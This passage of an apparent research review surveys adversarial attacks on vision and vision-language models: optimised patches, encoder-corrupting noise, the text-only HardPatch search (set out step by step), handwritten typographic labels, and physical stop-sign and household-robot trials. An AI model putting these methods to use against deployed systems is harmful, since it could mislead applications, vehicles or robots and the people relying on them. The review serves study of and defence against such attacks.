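The control supports part of this. "Toaster" is a defensible answer for a picture that contains both a banana and a toaster, yet the networks gave it less often for the toaster picture than for the optimised patches. But the program had searched for pixels that raise the probability of "toaster", so its patch should produce that answer more often than an ordinary picture does, whatever the mechanism.

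A better test would use a model that is not limited to one label. Brown and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that an object detector, which labels each item separately, would detect a toaster where the patch was and still find everything else. By the same reasoning, a vision-language model's description of the scene should include both the banana and a toaster.

Their design has the advantage of counting an attack as successful only when the model gives a particular wrong answer. A randomly placed patch sometimes covers the main object, and a model that then stops answering "banana" may be right to do so. "Toaster" would still be wrong, because covering the banana doesn't add a toaster to the picture. A test that counts only lost accuracy can't distinguish a patch that fools the model from one that hides the object.

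### Ready-made patches on 127 networks

Computing a new patch for every model takes time, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) therefore provides ten ready-made patches that anyone can paste into test photographs. Each has its own target, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar", and measures 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, about 5% of its area. The researchers computed the patches on three older networks together (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), using only 20 photographs for each patch. They rotated each patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. Pasting all ten into 5,000 photographs gave 50,000 test pictures.

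They ran these on 127 networks and recorded how often each network was still right and how often it gave the patch's target. The three networks used to compute the patches did worst. Networks with ordinary training that weren't used to compute the patches lost a modest amount of accuracy. They gave the target less often, but it was frequently among their top five or ten answers, so the patch had raised the target's score even when the target didn't come first.

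Adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones, but almost never predicted the target class. The patch may confuse these networks without steering them towards the target, or it may lower their accuracy simply by covering part of the object. Pintor and colleagues also tested randomly generated patches, which helps to distinguish these explanations. With random patches, a network's accuracy was closely related to its accuracy on unedited photographs.

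All ten patches came from networks without adversarial training, so the near-zero target rate doesn't show that such training protects against patches in general. A patch computed on an adversarially trained network might succeed. Pintor and colleagues present their benchmark as a quick approximate check, and it can only give an optimistic estimate of robustness against an attacker who targets the model directly.

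Three of the networks examined in detail were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, which makes them the closest of the group to foundation models. They had the highest accuracy both with and without patches, but the patches made them predict the target class about as often as networks trained with distorted or altered photographs. The extra data therefore did not remove the weakness.

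### One attack on many applications

Attackers can also target a foundation model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into vectors for later parts to use. Many applications use the same pretrained encoder, so an image edit that corrupts those vectors could damage all those applications at once.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), warned early on that a foundation model, like an operating system, is a single point of failure because so much software depends on it. They wrote that adversarial examples built against the model "could more easily transfer" to the applications adapted from it, but that these applications could also inherit robustness from a well-defended base model. A survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, treated inherited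 weakness as one of the main reasons image encoders are vulnerable.

The Stanford warning was about small changes to the input, and the main tests of it have used faint noise across the whole picture rather than patches. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) calls its attack Patch Representation Misalignment, but these "patches" are the small squares into which an encoder divides every picture. The attack changes the entire picture, altering each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

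It works without a target answer, or even a task. Let f be the encoder's vector for one square of the original picture and f′ its vector for the same square after the edit. The program adjusts the noise to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (f · f′) / (‖f‖ ‖f′‖), over all squares and all layers of the encoder

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It starts at 1, when the vectors point the same way, and falls as the edit turns f′ away from f. An application that relies on these directions then gets misleading information about every part of the picture.

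#### When the application keeps the encoder unchanged

The damage is severe when an application uses the same encoder the attacker has. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2, an image encoder trained without human labels. They built a classifier and a segmentation system on it. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to which kind of object, and the score measures how well the marked regions overlap with the true ones. One edit per picture cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed specifically for segmentation lowered the segmentation score slightly further, to 9.2, but left the classifier's accuracy at 40.6%.

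In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) also disrupted the attention weights, which determine how much each part of an image influences the others. For BLIP-2, a captioning model built on an encoder of this kind, a standard score for agreement with human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.07. For DINOv2, the typical error in estimated distances rose from 0.49 to 1.46.

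These attacks change a model's description of an image much more reliably than they produce a specific new one. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open vision-language models through their encoders, which hold 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. They allowed larger changes, from 5% to 20% of the brightness range. In at least 93% of attempts, a separate language model judged that the description no longer matched the original. When they tried to make each model describe a second, randomly chosen picture, the success rate ranged from about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% for Granite-Vision.

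Higher accuracy on unedited pictures also does not guarantee more resistance to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared two open models on questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on unedited pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

#### When the application uses a related encoder

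Hu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker has one version of CLIP and the application may use another. Their attack worsened the performance of more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. The table shows results for edits computed on a mid-sized version of CLIP (ViT-B/16) and tested on applications that all use other versions. The scores are on different scales, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

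| Application | Task | Score on original pictures | Score on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, larger version | Segmentation | 57.7 | 14.4 |
| CORA | Detecting familiar kinds of object | 36.8 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA | Captioning | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA | Answering questions | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| OpenFlamingo | Answering questions | 31.9 | 20.8 |

The attack affected question answering least. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models partly guess from the wording of the question, which the attack does not change. If so, they resist the attack because they rely less on the picture, which is not a strength.

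The shared pretraining seems to matter more than the shared architecture. Noise that Hu and colleagues computed on encoders with CLIP's architecture, but trained to classify photographs, transferred much less well. This directly supports the Stanford warning, because the applications' shared weakness came from the kind of foundation model they were built on.

Silva and colleagues found far less transfer. They computed edits on one version of CLIP and used them to disrupt searches for a picture's caption. The edits made the top result wrong only 2.4% of the time for ALBEF and 5.5% for TCL, two vision-language models with their own pretraining, and only 6.4% even for a version of CLIP with a different type of network. The last result is hard to reconcile with those of Hu and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues resized the pictures at random during the computation, which made their attack considerably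 stronger. They also allowed changes of 8 brightness steps, while Silva and colleagues allowed only 2 in their main search tests.

#### When the developer retrains the encoder

Developers often adapt a foundation model by training it further. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether an attack on the public encoder still works after this training. They used two methods to adapt three encoders to classify ImageNet photographs. Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters. LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The table gives accuracy on edited pictures, so low accuracy means the attack still works.

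| Encoder | No further training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

An application adapted with LoRA remains almost as vulnerable to this attack as the original encoder, while full fine-tuning removes most of the vulnerability. Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping a picture can defeat the attack. They computed the edits on the original encoder without trying to make them transfer, so a more determined attacker might do better against the retrained encoders.

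So the warning was right about faint edits to the whole picture, provided that the application keeps its encoder largely intact. Applications may not inherit a vulnerability to patches in the same way, because whole-picture noise can corrupt every square a little, while a patch has to work from one region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. An attacker also needs control over the image file to add whole-picture noise, but only needs to place a patch in the scene.

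### HardPatch: an attack that uses only the model's text

The encoder attacks need the parameters of the target's encoder or of a similar one. Someone using a commercial model usually has only its written answers. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, published a method for this situation in November 2026. They call it HardPatch, and it confines its changes to a few regions of the picture:

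1. The program divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid. It blacks out one of the 49 regions at a time and asks the model the same question about each version.
2. It uses CLIP's text encoder to measure the similarity S between each new answer and the original one. The influence of a region is 1 − S, and the program ranks the regions by influence.
3. It fills the most influential region with random noise δ. It then tries 200 small random changes to that noise, Δ₁ to Δ₂₀₀, and asks the model for an answer after each.
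4. It sets φₖ to 1 if change k moved the answer closer to the attacker's target text and to 0 if it didn't. It averages the successful changes, g = (1/200) Σ φₖΔₖ, and moves the noise one step in that direction: δ′ = δ + g/‖g‖.
5. It repeats this up to 100 times. If the answer is still too far from the target, it adds the next region, up to a maximum of four.

The search stops when the similarity between the answer and the target text exceeds 0.8. In the untargeted version, the program instead rewards changes that move the answer away from the original, and it stops when the similarity between the two drops below 0.6. Four of the 49 regions cover about 8% of the picture.

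The method replaces the gradient with trial and error. Its weak point is step 4, because a small change to the noise may leave the model's answer unchanged. If none of the 200 changes helps, every φₖ is 0 and the formula gives no direction.

#### What the similarity scores mean

Ai and colleagues tested HardPatch mainly on four open models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP), which classified pictures, captioned them and answered questions about them. The target output was usually the word "Unknown". Most of the results are average similarity scores rather than success rates. With unedited pictures, the models' answers scored 0.37 to 0.52 for similarity to "Unknown", so scores in that range indicate unrelated text. The attack raised the averages to between 0.80 and 0.88. In the untargeted version, similarity to the original answer fell from 1 to between 0.49 and 0.60.

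These averages are close to the stopping thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6, as expected from a program that stops as soon as it passes them. They suggest that the search usually reached its goal, but they don't show how much further it could have gone. A new answer can also have a low similarity to the original without being false.

A control largely rules out the possibility that the program, by altering the most influential regions, simply hides the object, in which case "Unknown" could be a reasonable reply. When the researchers blacked out regions without adding noise, the answers stayed very similar to the originals, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.93, and were no closer to "Unknown" than usual. The ranking step also matters. For LLaVA-1.5 on a classification task, the targeted score was 0.875 with the four most influential regions but 0.729 when the program took regions in random order.

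The results don't fit easily with the idea that a patch works by being the most salient object in view. HardPatch also moved answers towards "I am sorry" and "I cannot answer", which don't name objects. The noise seems to disrupt the model's whole answer rather than add an item to the description. But HardPatch selects its patterns differently from Brown and colleagues, so each account could be right about its own kind of patch.

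When Ai and colleagues altered the same regions in every picture, the attack needed more queries and its targeted scores were lower, because the influential regions differ between pictures. The main results therefore concern patches made for a single picture, which an attacker could not prepare in advance for an unknown scene.

#### Success rate and number of queries

One comparison does report success rates, without naming the target model.

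| Attack | What the attacker can use | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Model parameters | 91% | 10 |
| NES | Confidence scores | 72% | More than 1,000 |
| Noise over the whole picture | Text only | 69% | 300 |
| HardPatch | Text only | 81% | 150 |

The 150 queries are hard to reconcile with the method. Ranking the regions takes 49 queries, which leaves about 100, but a single round of step 4 needs 200. A hundred rounds on one region would take 20,000. Perhaps the researchers used much smaller settings for this comparison, but they don't explain the difference. Their timings also conflict. One table lists 3 to 10 seconds for an attack and another lists 2.4 minutes, which is enough for roughly 1,400 queries at their stated speed of about 0.1 seconds per query. The actual number of queries matters because a service could notice or limit thousands of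 near-identical requests more easily than 150.

It is also unclear what counts as a success. The paper's definition of a targeted attack requires the answer to match the target text exactly, but the program accepts any similarity above 0.8.

The strength of the noise is also unclear. The method as described replaces whole regions with noise, but for most experiments the paper also gives a limit of 16 brightness steps out of 255. If that limit is measured from the original picture, HardPatch makes faint local changes rather than the bold, opaque patches that Brown and colleagues used. The stated limit was 8 steps in a comparison with rival attacks, including the original patch method, yet the HardPatch scores there match the averages of its main results to three decimal places. Either the main results also used 8 steps, or the rival attacks were run with a tighter limit than HardPatch.

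#### Results on closed models

Ai and colleagues also tested two commercial models on ImageNet pictures. The average similarity to the target text was 0.759 for GPT-4V, OpenAI's early vision model, and 0.772 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. They do not specify which version of Claude 3.5 they used. The open models Qwen2-VL and Intern-VL scored 0.814 and 0.798.

The two commercial averages are below the stopping threshold of 0.8, so the attack must have failed to reach it on at least some pictures. There are no scores for the same models on unedited pictures, so it is impossible to calculate how much the attack changed their scores. The four main open models scored between 0.42 and 0.50 on unedited ImageNet pictures. If the commercial models started from a similar level, the effect was large, but a model that readily says it is unsure would start closer to "Unknown". Both commercial models are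 also more than two years old, so these figures are poor evidence about the commercial models people use now.

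## Tests of written words placed in images

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts a written word into the picture, and the model reports the word instead of the object. Against CLIP and similar models, a word handwritten on a piece of paper can have much the same effect as the patches in the previous tests, which a program had to compute.

### Why a word can work as a patch

CLIP learns to place each picture's vector near its caption's vector, and this training doesn't distinguish between objects and writing. If the caption of an advertisement contains "iPod", the word printed in the picture helps CLIP match the two, just as the device does.

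Captions often repeat words printed in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-recognition search of nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B, a public collection used to train many CLIP-type models. About 55% of the pictures contained text, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the printed words. When the researchers erased the text, the average similarity between picture and caption, as measured by OpenAI's original CLIP, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. OpenAI trained that model on a different collection, so the LAION figures are only indirect evidence about its training data. The researchers also trained new models on selected parts of LAION. Models trained on captions that repeated the printed text became good at spotting text but poor at most other tasks.

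CLIP classifies a photograph by scoring a caption for each possible answer and picking the caption with the highest score. The score is the cosine of the angle between the caption's vector and the photograph's. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the scores by about 100 and takes exponentials, so each 0.01 by which one caption outscores another multiplies its odds over that caption by about 2.7. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

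| Caption | Apple alone | Apple with a label reading "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a Granny Smith apple" | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| **Answer** | **Apple (99.9%)** | **iPod (98.2%)** |

The apple caption initially scores 0.07 higher than the iPod caption. The "iPod" label raises the iPod score by 0.09 and lowers the apple score by only 0.02. This total swing of 0.11 is larger than the apple's lead, so the answer changes. The attacker doesn't have to search for an effective pattern, because CLIP already learned to link the word to the object during training.

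### The 2021 demonstration

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported this attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects, and CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod.

They explained the result by looking at neurons, the individual units of the network. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". A neuron that detects people in Inception v1, an older image network, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. Another CLIP neuron responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, dollar signs placed on a picture of a dog can activate this neuron and make CLIP answer "piggy bank". *Dyslexify* later identified particular attention heads, components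 that move information between parts of the picture, through which CLIP passes on written text.

To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues pasted text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They then ran the altered photographs through a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features.

| Written text | Target answer | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
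| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached a 97% success rate. "Meow" is not the name of a cat, so the model must be responding to associations as well as names. But the researchers had looked for effective words, either by examining neurons or by trying the names of ImageNet classes. The rates therefore show how well a chosen word can work when it appears eight times, and are weak evidence of how well an arbitrary label would work.

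Conflicting text also distracts people. In the Stroop effect, they are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word's letters when the word names a different colour, such as "green" written in red. CLIP can't take extra time on such pictures, and it made errors on them at a very high rate.

### Faint pixel changes against written labels

In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort (2021) pasted handwritten stickers onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, then used gradients to compute faint pixel changes as a second attack. In one example, a sticker reading "deer" made CLIP classify a bird as a deer. The pixel changes then changed CLIP's answer to "automobile", with 98% confidence, although the sticker was still easy to read.

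Stickers with the correct name raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% on the 10,000 test pictures, but faint changes to a picture could still switch CLIP's answer to another class.

When Fort left the sticker untouched and altered only the rest of the bird picture, CLIP's confidence in "automobile" was still 96%. When he altered only the sticker, the attack often failed, perhaps because the sticker covered so little of the picture. He also moved an altered "deer" sticker to new photographs. In his examples, CLIP named the real object in those photographs despite both the word and the faint changes.

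The test favoured the pixel attack, which weakens the title's suggestion that pixel changes are the stronger attack. The pixel attack used the model's parameters, was tailored to each picture and came last. When Fort added another sticker afterwards, the answer moved back towards the word, and a further pixel attack reversed it again. He also shows examples rather than success rates. The test shows that the model's answer can still be changed when a legible label is present. However, an attacker without the parameters or control of the image file may only be able to use the label.

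### SCAM: the same photographs with and without writing

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how labels affect a much wider range of models. Nine people photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs include 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the word put back in a digital font. The scene and the note stay the same, so a difference in accuracy between versions should come from the writing.

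Researchers tested 99 CLIP-type models with two captions for each photograph, one for the object and one for the written word. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with digital text. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. A real application might not include the written word, such as "taxi", among its possible answers, in which case the word could lower accuracy less than it did in these tests.

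Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital labels are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones. Their counts for the CLIP-type models that did well on photographs without writing mostly support this, since the two kinds of label had the same outcome on 85% of photographs. Digital text fooled a model in 95% of the cases where handwriting did, but handwriting fooled a model in only 69% of the cases where digital text did. Tests with digital labels therefore overstate how often handwriting would fool these models.

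#### Model size and training data

Among CLIP-type models, the drop in score had no noticeable relation to the number of parameters and depended more on training. After training on 128 million examples from the DataComp collection, a ViT-B-32 model scored 90% on images without writing and 91% on images with it. After 13 billion examples, it scored 99% without writing and 79% with it. The longer training probably taught the model to read, which improved it in general but also made it vulnerable to this attack. The average drop of 26 points includes several weak models that the writing hardly affected.

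The choice of training pictures also affected the score. A ViT-B-16 model scored 89% on the handwritten version when its training data came unfiltered from one large pool. When the developers kept only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as a good match, the score was 71%. Findings by Lin and colleagues suggest this is because such a filter favours pictures whose printed text appears in the caption.

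#### Models with a language model attached

In many newer systems, an image encoder passes its vectors to a large language model, which writes the answer. Westerhoff and colleagues asked these systems what the image depicted, and the two choices were again the object and the written word.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten | Digital text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336), no language model | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
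| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Both LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row. On its own, that encoder chose the written word for about two thirds of the handwritten labels, yet the larger LLaVA model was right 85% of the time. The encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify the object, and a larger language model seems to make better use of it. Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B, however, so size isn't the only factor.

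Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness largely to the encoder, but their experiment provides little support for this. They built a small LLaVA model with an encoder that, when tested alone, had resisted written labels much better than the original encoder. Handwriting lowered the new model's accuracy by 44 points, compared with 42 for the original model. They tried only one replacement encoder and did not tune the training, so a better-designed combination might still help. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

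Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were the models most resistant to labels in the test. Newer versions have replaced both, and these results don't show how resistant those versions are.

### Two layers of text, of which models read one

When an image contains an object and a written label, both can influence a model's answer. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash et al., 2026) tested images with two competing pieces of text instead. Its font draws one phrase in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading, with the letters in the same positions. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

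The researchers made 300 such images and gave them to six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. In one prompt, they asked for all the text. In a second, they explained the two layers and told the model to read the shading as if the image were blurred. Ten people also took the test, with two readers per image. The table gives the share of phrases transcribed exactly, with the range across models and prompts.

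| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people read both phrases correctly in 96% of the images. The models could read the shaded letters only when shrinking the image had removed the outlines. The detailed prompt made some models return a second phrase more often, but that phrase was almost always wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 phrases per image and never got the shaded one right.

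If someone changed only the shaded phrase, people would notice the change, but the models would almost never detect it. That would be an invariance failure, whereas a typographic attack on an object usually produces a sensitivity failure.

The comparison with people is flawed because participants saw images at both sizes, and İncidelen and colleagues do not give the order. Anyone who saw the small version first would already have known the shaded phrase. Participants could also squint or move back from the screen, which has much the same effect as shrinking the image. A model that could resize the image and process it again might read both phrases, but the researchers did not test this. They also used only one font style, so we don't know whether models would miss a faint watermark or stamp in the same way.

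### When is following the label a mistake?

For the two-layer images, the task was to transcribe all the text, so leaving out a phrase was clearly wrong. The apple is less straightforward because the correct answer depends on the question. It should be "apple" if someone asks what the object is and "iPod" if they ask what the label says.

Rohin Shah raised a related objection in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), cautioning against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. He objected because CLIP had to choose from a list of single classes, none of which was "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod". In the illustrative example, that caption might score 0.34, beating both of the others. Gwern Branwen replied with links to demonstrations in which better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors. Some of CLIP's apparent confusion therefore comes from the captions it is given to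 choose from.

This defence doesn't apply to most of the SCAM results, because Westerhoff and colleagues asked the larger systems what the image depicted and offered the correct object as an option. A person who saw a clock beside a note reading "taxi" would choose the clock, so a model that chose the taxi was wrong.

But text is often good evidence. If someone asks what is in a closed tin, the label may be the only clue, and CLIP reached perfect accuracy with Fort's correct stickers. Following a label is a mistake when the question is about something visible in the picture and the label contradicts it. This mistake can have physical consequences. In *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), stickers made a simulated household robot fetch the wrong object.

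Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, tested whether models can ignore misleading words in an image while still reading relevant text. For each of 3,166 photographs, they wrote one question about an object and took another about text already in the scene. They then added a misleading word without covering the original text. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the object questions fell from 96.1% to 72.4%, and its score on the text questions fell from 84.0% to 78.9%. Added words closer in meaning to the correct object lowered performance more. A model that ignored all writing would pass the object questions but fail the text questions. When Waseda and colleagues trained models only to ignore the added words, most of them did get worse at reading.

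Models take some account of the question. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, altered the misleading text in 600 pictures and averaged the results for two open models. Accuracy was 89% without the text and 57% with it. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the words' appearance raised it only to 65%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%. In a larger experiment, text unrelated to the question had little effect, whether or not it suited the picture. The models seem to treat text as evidence when it could answer the question, which is sensible but allows false answers to mislead them.

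CLIP can't adjust in this way, because it computes the picture's vector without using the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes an instruction along with the picture and can then represent either the object or the written word.

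## Physical trials and reports from systems in use

In a digital test, the model receives exactly the pixels the attacker computed, whereas in a physical attack the printer, lighting and camera all alter the pattern first. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), defines the physical attacker as someone who can change the objects in front of a camera but not the camera or its image files. This attacker is more realistic than one who can edit the pixels directly, but also weaker.

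### From the printer to the model

Brown and colleagues printed their toaster patch as a sticker and put it on a table with a banana and a notebook. Adding the sticker changed VGG16's classification of the scene from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to compute the patch. They report the result as a pair of photographs and a video rather than a success rate.

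Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing. They were also unfamiliar with the app's model, so the trial can't show how much of the loss of effect came from printing and how much from poor transfer.

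*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measures more directly how much effect patches lose when printed. Patches pasted into image files lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. The same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large. Printing changed the colour of nearly every pixel, and the camera's readings fluctuated from moment to moment even in controlled conditions.

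Printed colours tend to look duller to a camera, but dullness alone may not explain why printed patches lose effectiveness. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), researchers pasted a simple imitation of the printed patch into image files and got much the same results as with the original. These results did not match what they saw in real scenes. Attackers can partly compensate by measuring the colour distortion. In *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robots, the attacker prints a board of reference colours, photographs it, and trains a small network to predict how the camera will record each colour. The attacker then uses the predicted colours to compute the patch.

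A patch weakens with distance because doubling the distance cuts its area in the picture to a quarter. In one trial in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision rose from 60% right next to a printed patch to 85% at nine metres; higher precision means a weaker attack. Brighter light also weakened the attack. Angle matters too, and Brown and colleagues advise keeping their sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

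### A patch that hides other objects

Brown and colleagues had predicted that their patch would not stop an object detector from finding other objects. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) showed that a patch computed for that purpose can do much more damage. Their program placed the patch at random positions and adjusted it to raise the error of YOLOv3, a fast object detector, on all the objects in a picture. The patch covered about 4% to 8% of the picture. At the detector's usual confidence setting, its mean average precision fell from 40.9 to 7.2 out of 100.

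The earlier DPatch method had seemed similarly powerful, but its patches contained pixel values outside the valid range for images. When Lee and Kolter restricted DPatch to valid pixel values and varied the patch's position, the detector still scored 26.8. It often detected the patch with high confidence but still found the other objects, much as Brown and colleagues had predicted. So whether a patch adds an object or hides the others depends on what the attacker optimises.

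Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of other objects, including moving ones, but affected distant objects less. They had to enlarge the patch at the sides of the picture, and it still failed to hide objects detected with high confidence. They give no success rate for this trial.

### Stickers on stop signs

In 2017, Ivan Evtimov, Dawn Song and colleagues showed that stickers on a stop sign could make an image model misclassify it. The experiment fooled only a classifier, although MIT Technology Review later wrote that such stickers had tricked a self-driving car into seeing a 45 mph speed limit. Other researchers soon objected that a car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches. In trials reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the detector still identified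 altered stop signs correctly in most video frames.

A version of the sticker attack, called RP2, hides the sign from an object detector. Its designers reported a success rate of 63.5% at distances up to 30 feet (about nine metres). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, got 61.0% when they repeated that test. They then stood the printed sign at the roadside, as in real traffic, and moved the camera in the direction of travel instead of straight towards the sign. The table shows how often YOLO v2, an earlier version of the same detector, found the sign.

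| Distance from the sign | Plain sign found | Sign with RP2 stickers found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.2% for the attack, which is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over nine distance bands. But five of those bands lie beyond 20 metres, where the detector couldn't find the sign even without stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without them. The attack made a large difference only in the last metre before the sign left the camera's view, when it was too late to brake.

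### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang and colleagues fed these detection rates, and those for four other combinations of attack and detector, into a driving simulator. The simulated car never passed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the attacks had an average success rate of about 45% by the usual measure. *SoK* (2022) reports similar simulations, in which two attacks caused no violations at any speed and a third worked only at 10 mph.

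The car stopped because its software keeps tracking an object after the detector loses it. The software discards a sign only after the detector misses it for a set number of frames in a row, between 5 and 40 in the settings that Wang and colleagues tested. If an attack has a 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of hiding it in five given frames in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. For 40 frames it is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance band, so it may have made long gaps rarer than they would be on a road, where a single cause such as glare can make a detector miss many frames in a row.

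The researchers then redesigned the attacks to exploit the car's whole control system. The original programs sampled all apparent sign sizes equally often, but an approaching car spends most of its time far from the sign. At constant speed, driving from 40 metres to 20 takes twice as long as driving from 20 to 10, and the sign doubles in apparent size over each stretch. The number of frames in which the sign has apparent size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². The new programs sampled sizes from this distribution and excluded distances at which the car could no longer stop in time or could not yet detect the sign.

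At 25 mph, the redesigned RP2 stickers made the car pass the stop line in all ten runs, compared with none for the original stickers. The usual measure of attack success rose only from 71% to 88%. Across all attacks and speeds tested, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. So the failure of the original attacks doesn't mean that cars are safe from better ones.

With different braking and tracking settings, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs. Patterned T-shirts that other researchers had designed to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs before the redesign and 82% after.

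### A household robot that trusts a label

In a May 2026 study, Iranmanesh and Liu traced how a wrong classification led a robot to take a wrong action. The robot had to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The trial ran entirely in the Habitat simulator, using an existing robot-control program, HomeRobot. They placed a sticker bearing the object's name closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself.

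Without an attack, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 trials, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the sticker on these 59 so that they could attribute any new mistake to it. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them (67.8%), taking the sticker itself in 37 and a knife in front of the sticker in three. In seven cases it completed the delivery.

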